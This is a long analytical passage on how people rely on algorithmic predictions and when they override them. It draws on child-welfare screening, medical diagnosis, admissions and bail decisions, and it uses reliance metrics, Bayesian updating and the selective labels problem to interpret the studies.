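Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is better than one's own judgement and departing from it when it is worse. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition, agreeing with correct recommendations and disagreeing with incorrect ones, but notes that the literature does not define the term well. One problem with this definition is that it includes cases in which the prediction changed nothing. If a doctor and a model both diagnose pneumonia correctly, the definition counts this as appropriate reliance even though the doctor did not need the model.

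Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at disagreements. Each person records a judgement, sees the prediction, and then makes a final decision. The researchers calculate "relative AI reliance", which is how often people who were wrong switch to a correct prediction, and "relative self-reliance", which is how often people who were right keep their judgement despite a wrong prediction.

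Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 40 yes-or-no diagnoses:

| Doctor's first judgement | Prediction | Cases | Doctor switches | Doctor holds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 | 4 |

relative AI reliance = 18 / 30 = 60 percent

relative self-reliance = 4 / 10 = 40 percent

The doctor was right in 10 of these cases before seeing the predictions and in 22 afterwards, so the model helped. But the doctor switched in 60 percent of cases when the prediction was right and also in 60 percent when it was wrong, which shows no ability to tell good predictions from bad ones. If a person switches at random, however often, their rate of switching when the prediction is right and their rate of not switching when it is wrong will add up to 100 percent. Only a higher total suggests that the person can tell the difference.

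This check changes how to read the first experiment to use the two rates, in which Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be wrong on half of them. Participants who saw its predictions without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.6 percent and a relative self-reliance of 71.9 percent. The researchers took the self-reliance rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two rates add up to only 101.5 percent. Participants switched about 30 percent of the time when the advice was right and 28 percent when it was wrong, so they were mostly just reluctant to switch.

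Judging each prediction separately is more accurate only if the person can recognise enough of the model's errors. If the errors follow no pattern the person can detect, the most accurate policy is to follow either the person or the model in every case, whichever is right more often. In the example above, the doctor would have been right 30 times out of 40 by always switching. Colorado screeners can use the new allegation, which the model lacks, to recognise errors. Their grounds for overruling the score are weaker when they find the family's history less worrying, since the model has already taken that history into account.

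Calculating the two rates requires a known right answer and a judgement recorded before the person sees the prediction. Child-welfare screening usually provides neither. A child's removal from home is only a proxy for the right answer, and Colorado teams see the score before they decide, so there is no earlier judgement to compare with their decision. A risk score of 12 also can't be right or wrong in the way a diagnosis can.

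*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that do not need a right answer. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. The weight of advice applies to numerical estimates and is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

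Someone who first estimates a risk at 20 percent, sees a prediction of 40 percent and settles on 25 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. This weight measures how much the advice influenced the final estimate, but not whether that much influence was justified.

### Trust that comes from agreement

Zytek and colleagues asked screeners what affected their trust. They built a tool, also called Sibyl, that shows explanations next to the risk score. Thirteen screeners tried it on descriptions of past reports and completed 73 case analyses between them. After each case, they rated their trust in the prediction on a five-point scale and could write what made them trust the model more or less.

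The screeners gave 56 written reasons. The researchers set aside three that did not match the rating and sorted the other 53 into themes. Forty-one were reasons for trusting the model. The most common, given in 10 answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's intuition. In three more answers, the reason was that the explanation agreed with the screener's intuition. Of the 12 reasons for distrust, three were that the score disagreed with the screener's intuition.

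These counts are small and depend on how the researchers divided the themes. Another 21 answers mentioned the displayed factors, but the researchers split them among three themes. The screeners also saw synthetic data for the factors, so the study cannot show whether they were right to trust the model in any given case.

Two of the comments under distrust give good reasons not to follow a high score, but they are not really about trust, because neither suggests that the estimated probability of removal was wrong. One screener wrote that the case was for law enforcement and not for child protection, and another that the agency might have dealt with the matter during an open case.

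The screeners seem to have trusted the score more than they used it. In 43 of the 56 answers, the respondent had at least moderate trust in the prediction. Yet screeners said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in only 15.6 percent of cases, compared with 46.4 percent for the data scientists and social scientists in the study. One person in that second group had no idea what was going on in a case and deferred completely to the model.

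A team that trusts scores because they match its own view loses that reason when a score differs. Yet this is the only case in which trust could change the decision, since the team would make the same decision anyway if the score matched. This fits the Larimer County teams' tendency to disregard scores that differ from their view.

Agreement is also a poor test of accuracy. Suppose a screener judges 70 percent of cases correctly, and a model that errs independently of her is right in 90 percent. On yes-or-no questions, they will agree in 66 percent of cases, with both right in 63 percent and both wrong in 3 percent. A second model that reproduces her judgement will agree with her every time but be right in only 70 percent of cases. If she trusts whichever model agrees with her more, she will choose the second, which can't correct any of her mistakes.

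A screener could use agreement more sensibly by testing the model on cases where she has strong grounds for being sure of the answer, then giving its score more weight in cases where she is unsure. This helps only if her trust carries over from one case to the next. Learning whether she or the model was right in past disagreements would be better still, but screeners rarely get the necessary feedback on outcomes.

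### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Feedback can also lead people to distrust a good model. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a model's predictions, typically after seeing the model err, even when it is more accurate than the person. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to use MBA students' applications to forecast how well the students had done.

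Their first experiment had 361 participants in four groups. In a practice round, one group saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their pay on the model's forecasts or their own. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen that its forecasts were more accurate than theirs. Across the experiments with this task, people's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's.

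Losing some confidence in a model after it makes a mistake is reasonable. The participants were wrong to lose confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Logg, Minson and Moore, seems to show the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people estimated someone's weight from a photograph and could revise their estimate after seeing advice. Everyone saw the same number, but half were told it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. On average, people moved their estimates 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

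The two results are compatible. Logg and her colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and they were comparing it with other people. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experts. National-security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. A screener is more like these professionals than like someone guessing a stranger's weight, because she has her own view, experience to support it and perhaps a memory of a score that looked absurd.

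People can also rely on a system too much. Automation bias means following a prediction despite available information that shows it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid made errors of omission when it failed to announce an event, responding correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's instructions even though the gauges, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted them.

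In child welfare, an error of omission would be failing to look closely at a report because the score was low. An error of commission would be sending an investigator because the score was high, despite clear evidence that the family was safe.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether to expect automation bias or algorithm aversion. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a machine, where someone could in principle check the answer. They have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where every forecaster is sometimes wrong. By this reasoning, screeners should lean towards aversion, but they also face complex tasks and time pressure, which tend to increase automation bias. Having to account for one's decisions tends to reduce that bias.

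### Doctors and faulty advice

Much of the experimental evidence doesn't come from experts working in their own field. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used lay participants, and that almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Medicine allows a better test because researchers can give doctors cases with known diagnoses and plant errors in the advice.

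In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested how 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of patients' breathing failure with and without a model's suggestions. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without the model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a version with a deliberate, systematic bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that visual explanations did not remove this effect.

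Newer trials use large language models, which produce written answers and arguments as well as predictions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3 percent, while the group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent.

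The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead doctors who had the training, but it doesn't show how much harm the advice did. Both groups received recommendations, so part of the gap between them may come from good advice helping the other group. A third group with no recommendations would have separated the two effects.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both of Schemmer's rates among 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system, and the sources it cited. The physician judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

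Physicians who were wrong switched to a correct answer from CORA in 64.3 percent of cases. Physicians who were right still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35.4 percent) where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. They switched much more often when CORA was right, so they could tell good advice from bad far better than the people judging hotel reviews.

The cited sources seem to have influenced both kinds of decision:

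| Physician's view of the sources | Switched to a correct answer | Held out against a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA was right on 92.9 percent of questions where most of the physicians rating the sources thought they supported its answer, and on 65.8 percent of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians who had been right switched to it. The sources may not be the whole cause, because the study did not assign them at random, and physicians may have been less certain from the start on questions where a source was misleadingly convincing. The figures for how often physicians kept their right answers are also based on only 48 cases.

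The physicians were selective about CORA's answers, but they were still less accurate than the system alone. The counts in the paper imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5 percent of the cases, compared with 82.6 percent for the physicians who consulted it. They lost more accuracy by rejecting correct answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. *AI Consilium* describes a similar pattern in a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues. The language model GPT-4 performed strongly alone, but access to it did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning.

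That doesn't mean doctors should always defer to the system. Exam questions contain everything needed for the answer, whereas a doctor with a real patient may know something the system does not. One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other, and neither rate reflects this. But the results show that doctors can rely too much on a system in some cases and too little in others, so urging them to trust it more, or less, would reduce one kind of mistake and probably increase the other.

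### Two scores for the same applicant

University admissions officers choose a class that has to meet several goals at once, and nobody can say afterwards which rejected applicants they should have admitted. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, therefore asked whether officers would have made a different decision about the same applicant if they had seen a different score.

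Deliberately showing officers a misleading score for a real applicant would be unethical, so the researchers instead used predictive multiplicity, in which models with similar overall accuracy give the same person different predictions. Some of the models tested on Allegheny County's records did this.

The experiment took place at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores, and applications had increased. Admissions officers saw scores from 1 to 10, based on a model's estimates of applicants' probability of admission, and could use them to decide which files to read early or more closely. The university did not automatically admit or reject anyone based on the score.

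The researchers built two models with the same method and factors. They fitted one to applications from 2020–21 and the other to those from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. On earlier applications not used to fit either model, the AUCs were 0.869 and 0.878. But the models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

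Lee and colleagues call their measure algorithmic sensitivity. For applicants on whom the models disagree, it is the average change in the probability of admission caused by showing the higher score instead of the lower one:

algorithmic sensitivity = P(admitted if officers see the higher score) − P(admitted if officers see the lower score)

A sensitivity of zero means that, on average, it makes no difference which score officers see. If officers admitted 40 percent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 30 percent when they saw the lower one, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

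The estimate was 0.42 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.21. If the choice of score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The experiment provides little evidence that officers were swayed by the score they saw, and it makes it very unlikely that they simply copied that score into their decisions.

A small or absent effect is harder to establish, because the university admitted only 5.44 percent of applicants. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.0 percent when they saw the lower score and 4.4 percent when they saw the higher one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The experiment therefore cannot rule out an increase of one percentage point, which on a base of 4 percent would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter.

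The low admission rate may also create a floor effect. Officers would reject most applicants whichever score they saw, so the average across all applicants could hide an effect on the few who are close to admission. Lee and colleagues checked this by looking at 3,561 applicants on whom the models disagreed and to whom at least one model gave a 9 or 10. They again found an average effect close to zero. But officers admitted only about one in ten of these applicants, and the paper's standard errors imply a margin of about two percentage points either way. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but one large enough to matter to applicants is still possible.

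In almost half of the disagreements, the two scores differed by a single point on the ten-point scale, a gap officers might reasonably ignore. If the scores influenced decisions, larger gaps should have had larger effects. The researchers report that the estimated effects followed no pattern, but their breakdown by gap size appears to contain a sign error. Where the first model's score was three points higher, officers admitted 5.3 percent of applicants when they saw that score and 1.6 percent when they saw the lower one. The paper lists this as a negative effect, and the same reversal affects the other gaps where the first model's score was higher.

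With the signs corrected, the effect is positive for gaps of two and three points but negative for a gap of five, so there is no steady trend. But across all gaps of two points or more, the paper's admission rates imply that showing the higher score raised admissions by about 1.1 percentage points, from 3.1 to 4.2 percent. Nobody planned this comparison, and choosing a cut-off after seeing the results can make chance look like a pattern. The result is still a good reason to repeat the experiment with more applicants whose two scores are far apart.

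Even a sensitivity of zero would have more than one explanation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant. The researchers call the scores consequential because officers admitted more applicants at each higher score. But a model that predicts admissions well would produce that pattern even if no officer looked at its scores. Every officer was also given a score, so the experiment cannot show how they would have decided without one.

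Low sensitivity protects applicants from the university's arbitrary choice of model, but it is not the same as appropriate reliance. An officer who ignores every score is unaffected by differences between models but also learns nothing from a good prediction. Lee and colleagues caution that decisions may be more sensitive where the rules tie them closely to the score. In Allegheny County, for example, replacing the tool's model with an equally accurate one would change which families the software marks "screen in" before any screener has used her judgement.

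## What users do when they disagree with the model

When a screener sees little danger in a report but the model gives it a risk score of 19, the two may be using different information. The screener may know, for example, that the father whose record raised the score is in jail and has no contact with the child. The disagreement may also arise because the screener wants to know whether the child is safe this week, while the model estimates the chance of a removal within two years. Or one of them may be wrong, because the database linked the mother to a stranger's criminal record or the screener skimmed past three earlier reports.

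Each cause calls for a different response. If the information differs, she should combine the prediction with what she knows. If the aims differ, she has to decide how much the two-year risk should count in today's decision, which a better estimate of that risk won't settle. If there has been a mistake, she should look for it, since a compromise between a right answer and a wrong one is still partly wrong. But the screen shows a score of 19 in every case, so she can't tell from it which cause applies.

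The Larimer County teams that Zytek and colleagues observed either ignored a score they disagreed with or looked for a way to justify the score. Ignoring it makes sense if it measures something other than what the team wants to know, and looking for a justification makes sense if someone may have made a mistake. A team with information the model lacks should do neither, because both the score and the team's information are useful.

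### Combining a prediction with new information

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine them. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a tool estimates a 14 percent probability of removal, and a teacher then phones with a detail that is four times as common in cases that end in removal as in cases that do not. This "four times" is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

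odds before the call = 0.14 / 0.86 ≈ 0.163

odds after the call = 4 × 0.163 ≈ 0.651

probability after the call = 0.651 / 1.651 ≈ 39 percent

Similarly, a reassuring detail four times as common in cases that do not end in removal as in those that do would lower the probability to about 4 percent.

The calculation is correct only if the call contains information the model has not already used. Suppose the teacher mainly says that people are always reporting this family. Such remarks may well be four times as common before removals as in other cases. But the model has already counted the earlier reports, which may be why its estimate is as high as 14 percent, so multiplying by four would count them twice.

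The likelihood ratio should therefore compare families with the same history:

likelihood ratio = P(call | removal, history) / P(call | no removal, history)

If the teacher only repeats the history, this ratio is about 1, and the probability should stay at 14 percent. If she also mentions a new bruise, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the probability to about 20 percent. A screener who used the original ratio of four would get almost 40 percent.

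Screeners don't have these ratios and wouldn't have time to use them, but they can still consider whether a fact adds information that isn't in the family's record. In Colorado it often does, because the model doesn't use the new allegation. Even there, the allegation and the record overlap somewhat, since a family with a long history of neglect reports is more likely to be the subject of another one. Screeners also can't judge the overlap well without knowing which factors the model uses, and the Colorado designers agreed not to disclose them.

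### How radiologists combined the two

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals do this without being given any ratios. They first released the study in 2023 and have revised it since. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists looked for abnormalities in chest X-rays, drawn from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. They worked under four conditions:

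| | No AI prediction | AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **No clinical history** | X-ray only | X-ray and the AI's probabilities |
| **Clinical history** | X-ray, doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results | All of these |

The AI used only the X-ray. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of each answer by comparing it with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

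By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have reached 0.88. But showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, whereas showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave a middling one. They also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and reduced that of radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the abnormality. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

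To find out what was going wrong, the researchers used the estimates of 68 radiologists who had read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI. They fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own view)

Someone who combined the two correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction much less weight than their own view. b was 0.53 in a version that fitted less well, but it was lower than d in every version.

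The researchers found that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This double counting, described above, helps explain why the AI made some readings worse. Underweighting can't explain it, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer.

In an invented example, 20 percent of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, decides it is probably harmless, and puts the probability of the abnormality at 10 percent. The AI's estimate is 40 percent. Because this is above the 20 percent base rate, she will raise her estimate to 23 percent if she treats the AI's as independent evidence. If she gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, she will raise it to about 12.5 percent. But if the AI has responded to the same shadow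 she has already considered, she may have no reason to raise it at all. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 examples of its output. Knowing roughly what a model's inputs are is evidently not enough to prevent double counting. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its predictions. This conclusion is based on averages, but 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

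Screeners can make the same mistake with family histories. A screener who is worried by a thick file, and then more worried by a score of 19, has probably counted the file twice, because the score already reflects it. The score would better justify her added worry if her initial worry had come from the phone call.

### What Allegheny's workers knew

The most detailed account of how screeners handle disagreements comes from Allegheny County. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. A screener there takes the call, looks up the records, runs the tool and recommends a decision, and a supervisor then decides. The researchers watched only 7 recommendations by screeners and 14 decisions by supervisors that involved the tool, so much of their evidence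 is what workers said about their own practice.

Workers often had information that the tool lacked. In one case, they overrode a high score because they thought it was high mainly because the county's data included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit, and the workers screened the report in.

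Screeners also knew the reasons behind some of the facts the model used. The model counts a family's earlier reports, but a screener who has spoken to the people involved may recognise those reports as retaliation in a custody dispute. She may also realise that a caller has misunderstood a family's culture.

Some of their objections were weaker. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a worker says that somebody's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". That may be true of that person, but developers can estimate from thousands of cases how much an old record matters on average, and a worker who thinks it never matters is probably wrong. Her objection is stronger if she knows more about the parent. One screener whom Kawakami and colleagues observed had other signs that a parent with a clean record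 over the past decade had "started a new life".

More context does not always improve predictions, either. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which children at a Midwestern agency would not return to their parents. A model based on scores from a parenting questionnaire identified 16.7 percent of these cases, and one based on the topics in caseworkers' notes identified 35.7 percent. A coin toss would have identified half, while also wrongly flagging half of the other families. The result shows that a rich description of a family can still be a poor guide to what will happen. It doesn't rule out that caseworkers' knowledge is useful, because reducing a note to a mixture of topics removes most of the detail a person would use.

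### Guessing at the reasons for a score

The Allegheny workers needed to know what information the model had used before they could tell whether their own knowledge added anything. The county had told them little because it feared that they would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. After several years with the tool, most still knew very little about how it worked.

Screeners tried to understand the scores on their own. They researched a family and then bet informally on "what this score's gonna be". They discussed surprising scores across the office, although the official procedure assigns only one screener and one supervisor to a report. Some ran the tool with and without a particular family member and compared the results.

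Many of the workers' conclusions were broadly right. They believed that scores rose with the number of earlier reports, a family's contact with public services and the number of people in the report, and that younger children scored higher. Kawakami and colleagues point out that the workers were wrong about the number of people, because the model gives the number of children a negative weight. But the workers may have been right about the score they saw, since the tool displays only the highest score of any child.

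Other guesses about how the tool worked were wrong. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, but when she reran a case after adding allegations of neglect and a caregiver's substance abuse, the score rose. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when she ran the tool again, though nothing in the data seemed to have changed. Experiences like this led some workers to see the tool as unreliable.

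A screener who guesses wrong about why a score is high can override it by mistake. If she believes that a score of 19 comes from a series of spiteful reports, she will reasonably discount it. But if it actually comes from something else in the family's records, she has dismissed the warning for a reason that doesn't apply. One screener admitted that it was easy to keep assuming a single factor must be responsible.

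The secrecy also did not rule out manipulation. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, said they avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering data if they thought this would raise the score unfairly.

### A different question

Some disagreements would have remained even if the workers had understood the model perfectly. They saw their job as checking whether children were safe now, while the tool predicted whether children would be removed from their homes within two years. The designers chose the longer period to make workers consider more than the immediate allegation. In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues quote, a deputy director of the county's human services department treated the workers' focus on the allegation as a problem of getting them to trust the score.

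Lack of trust was only part of the reason workers disagreed with the model. Some rejected basing a screening decision on long-term risk. Others accepted it in principle but did not know how to weigh a two-year risk against an allegation that sounded minor. A supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old who gets a high score after a report of truancy. The score may be an accurate estimate of the chance of removal, and the supervisor may also be right that missing school does not put a teenager in immediate danger. Bayes' rule can't resolve this disagreement because the chance of removal and immediate danger are different quantities.

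One screener also objected that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk that the tool predicts.

All four supervisors and some of the screeners said the score helped when they were undecided. One screener valued it as a check on her own bias, for example when a dirty house might be affecting her judgement of a family. But the workers generally disregarded scores of about 10 to 14, as workers in Douglas County did with mid-range scores. The AI in the radiology experiment also helped people who were unsure.

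### Approval, written reasons and monitoring

In Allegheny County, a supervisor who screens out a report that the tool marks as high-risk must write down the reason. The tool's designers meant this step to slow people down and make them reflect. At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team also discusses how often workers override these high-risk recommendations.

Workers mostly found it tedious to write down their reasons for not following a recommendation. Following one requires no explanation, so some may have done so just to avoid the writing. The text box was also meant for reporting errors in the score, but workers usually got no reply. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers gave up commenting.

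The county also did not tell the tool's users what later happened to the families, so the users had few ways to find out whether they or the tool had been right. They mostly judged the tool's accuracy by whether the score fitted what they knew of the case, so when they disagreed with the score, they had little to go on except their initial opinion.

The monitoring had a more direct effect. Nobody had told the workers how many overrides were too many, but in some months they felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit. Some said they occasionally went along with a score against their own judgement. One described talking a screener through a high-risk report with a minor allegation because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

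The pressure also affected reports that the rules did not cover. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her change a recommendation from "screen out" to "screen in" after seeing a high score. She explained, "I have to recommend it", but the score was below the level at which the tool marks a report as a mandatory screen-in.

Supervisors also faced complaints from caseworkers, who have to investigate every report that is screened in. Caseworkers sometimes objected to cases that supervisors had accepted only because of the high-risk rule, and supervisors found these decisions hard to explain because caseworkers never see the score. One supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. Another worker thought that following the tool every time would require at least 50 percent more caseworkers.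 That figure is an impression, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* describes discrepancies between the perceived and actual effects of such tools.

Caseworkers outside Allegheny face these burdens too. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports a two-year study of an agency whose caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. When the algorithms disrupted decisions or office procedures, the caseworkers had to repair the damage themselves, with little time and under pressure from the organisation.

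The Allegheny workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, and they also argued less among themselves about its scores. They put their reduced disagreement with the tool down to habit and to having given up on improving it. A manager who saw only a falling override rate could easily mistake this for growing confidence.

### Error, preference or new information

Hospitals have the same difficulty in interpreting overrides. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a review in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of computer alerts about medication. People usually take such figures as a sign that the alerts are failing. Singh and his co-authors propose treating each override as evidence of what the clinician prefers, which developers could use to improve the recommendations. They distinguish five reasons for an override,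 and similar reasons arise in child welfare:

| Reason | Clinical example | Child-welfare counterpart | What the override suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A patient says she isn't taking her medicine, and her chart doesn't show this | A caller describes a worrying visitor | The model lacks information |
| Judgement | A doctor rejects a drug because of a blood result the system also had | A team thinks an old conviction no longer matters | The model or the user may be wrong |
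| Workflow | There is no time to counsel the patient at this visit | A supervisor wants to spare overworked caseworkers | Nothing about the prediction |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | State law requires an investigation despite a low score | Nothing about the prediction |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on this drug | A screener doesn't know how to use a two-year risk | The user needs help |

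An override can therefore reflect a preference, new information, a mistake, a rule or a shortage of staff. Counting all overrides as errors would penalize the screener who knew about the visitor, while a model trained to treat them all as corrections would learn to copy users' mistakes. Screeners' reasons alone don't show whether their overrides improve decisions.

In the paper's hypothetical example of the second mistake, 35 of 50 primary-care doctors reject a recommended heart-failure drug because they are not confident about prescribing it. A system that treats their overrides as preferences will stop recommending the drug, although the recommendation was right and the doctors needed support. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They propose estimating each clinician's skill alongside the quality of the recommendations, so that an override by someone who lacks the relevant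 skill counts for less.

This proposal is largely untested. Employees of a company, Altitude, developed it from a system in use with patients, and they say that validation is still under way. Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so the system would have to infer the reason from patterns in their behaviour. It could easily misclassify a doctor who has a good private reason as one who lacks confidence.

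Asking users why they disagreed with the model works only if they have no reason to hide the answer. A supervisor who screened out a report because her caseworkers were overloaded may prefer to write that the allegation was minor. Both may be true, and the record won't show which one led to her decision. Recording users' first judgement before they see the score would at least show when it differed from the score.

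Recording decisions only as "accepted" or "overridden" also misses partial agreement. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which intensive-care clinicians followed, considered or ignored an AI's recommendations for treating sepsis, and sometimes negotiated with them. Screeners can similarly decline to investigate a family with a high score but offer it services.

Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. The paper describes a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95 percent of recommendations without examining them. That rate is almost no evidence of whether the recommendations are good. Similarly, the Allegheny screener who changed her mind because she felt she had to would appear in the county's data as agreeing with the tool.

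## Whether overrides correct the model's errors

Overriding a model improves decisions only if the person is right more often than the model when the two disagree. This is hard to check because the decision often determines whether anyone sees the outcome. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

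Suppose a model advises a court on 1,000 defendants and recommends releasing 800 of them. The judge overrides the model 200 times, detaining 100 people it would have released and releasing 100 it would have detained. "Misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested for a new offence before trial.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recommends release** | 700 people, 84 cases of misconduct | 100 people, outcome unknown |
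| **Model recommends detention** | 100 people, 20 cases of misconduct | 100 people, outcome unknown |

The judge released 800 people, and 104 of them (13 percent) committed misconduct. The model would also have released 800, swapping the 100 people the judge released against its advice for the 100 she detained against its advice. If h of those 100 detained people would have committed misconduct, then

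model's misconduct rate = (84 + h) / 800

The overrides helped if h is above 20 and did harm if it is below 20. But h could be anything from 0 to 100, so the model's rate could be anywhere from 10.5 to 23 percent.

The comparison was meant to test whether the judge had a useful reason for detaining these 100 people, so we can't assume that they resemble the 700 whom both the judge and the model wanted to release. Misconduct among the 700 was 12 percent, so under that assumption h would be 12 and the model would come out ahead of the judge.

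In child welfare, the missing outcomes are mostly those of families that screeners left alone.

The decision can also change the outcome. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four groups, according to whether a new arrest would follow if the judge did or did not require cash bail (money that a defendant must post to get out of jail):

| Group | New arrest without cash bail? | New arrest with cash bail? |
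|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary risk score estimates only the chance that a defendant will be arrested again if released without cash bail, so it should be high for both the "preventable" and the "hopeless" group. If a judge overrides a high score and releases a "hopeless" defendant without bail, the defendant's next arrest will look like the judge's mistake, even though bail would not have prevented it.

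Imai and his co-authors ran a randomised trial in Utah, in which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation for some defendants but not for others. Their counts imply that, among defendants recommended for release without bail, judges required cash bail from about 72 percent when they saw the recommendation and about 80 percent when they did not.

When judges required bail against the tool's recommendation, 14.8 percent of the defendants had a new arrest within two years, compared with 11.8 percent when the judge and the tool agreed on release. The judges may have recognised some of the riskier people, or the bail decision, which can mean time in jail, may have made a new arrest more likely. Imai and colleagues warn that comparisons like this cannot show how often the judges were right.

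### The fault in Allegheny County's tool

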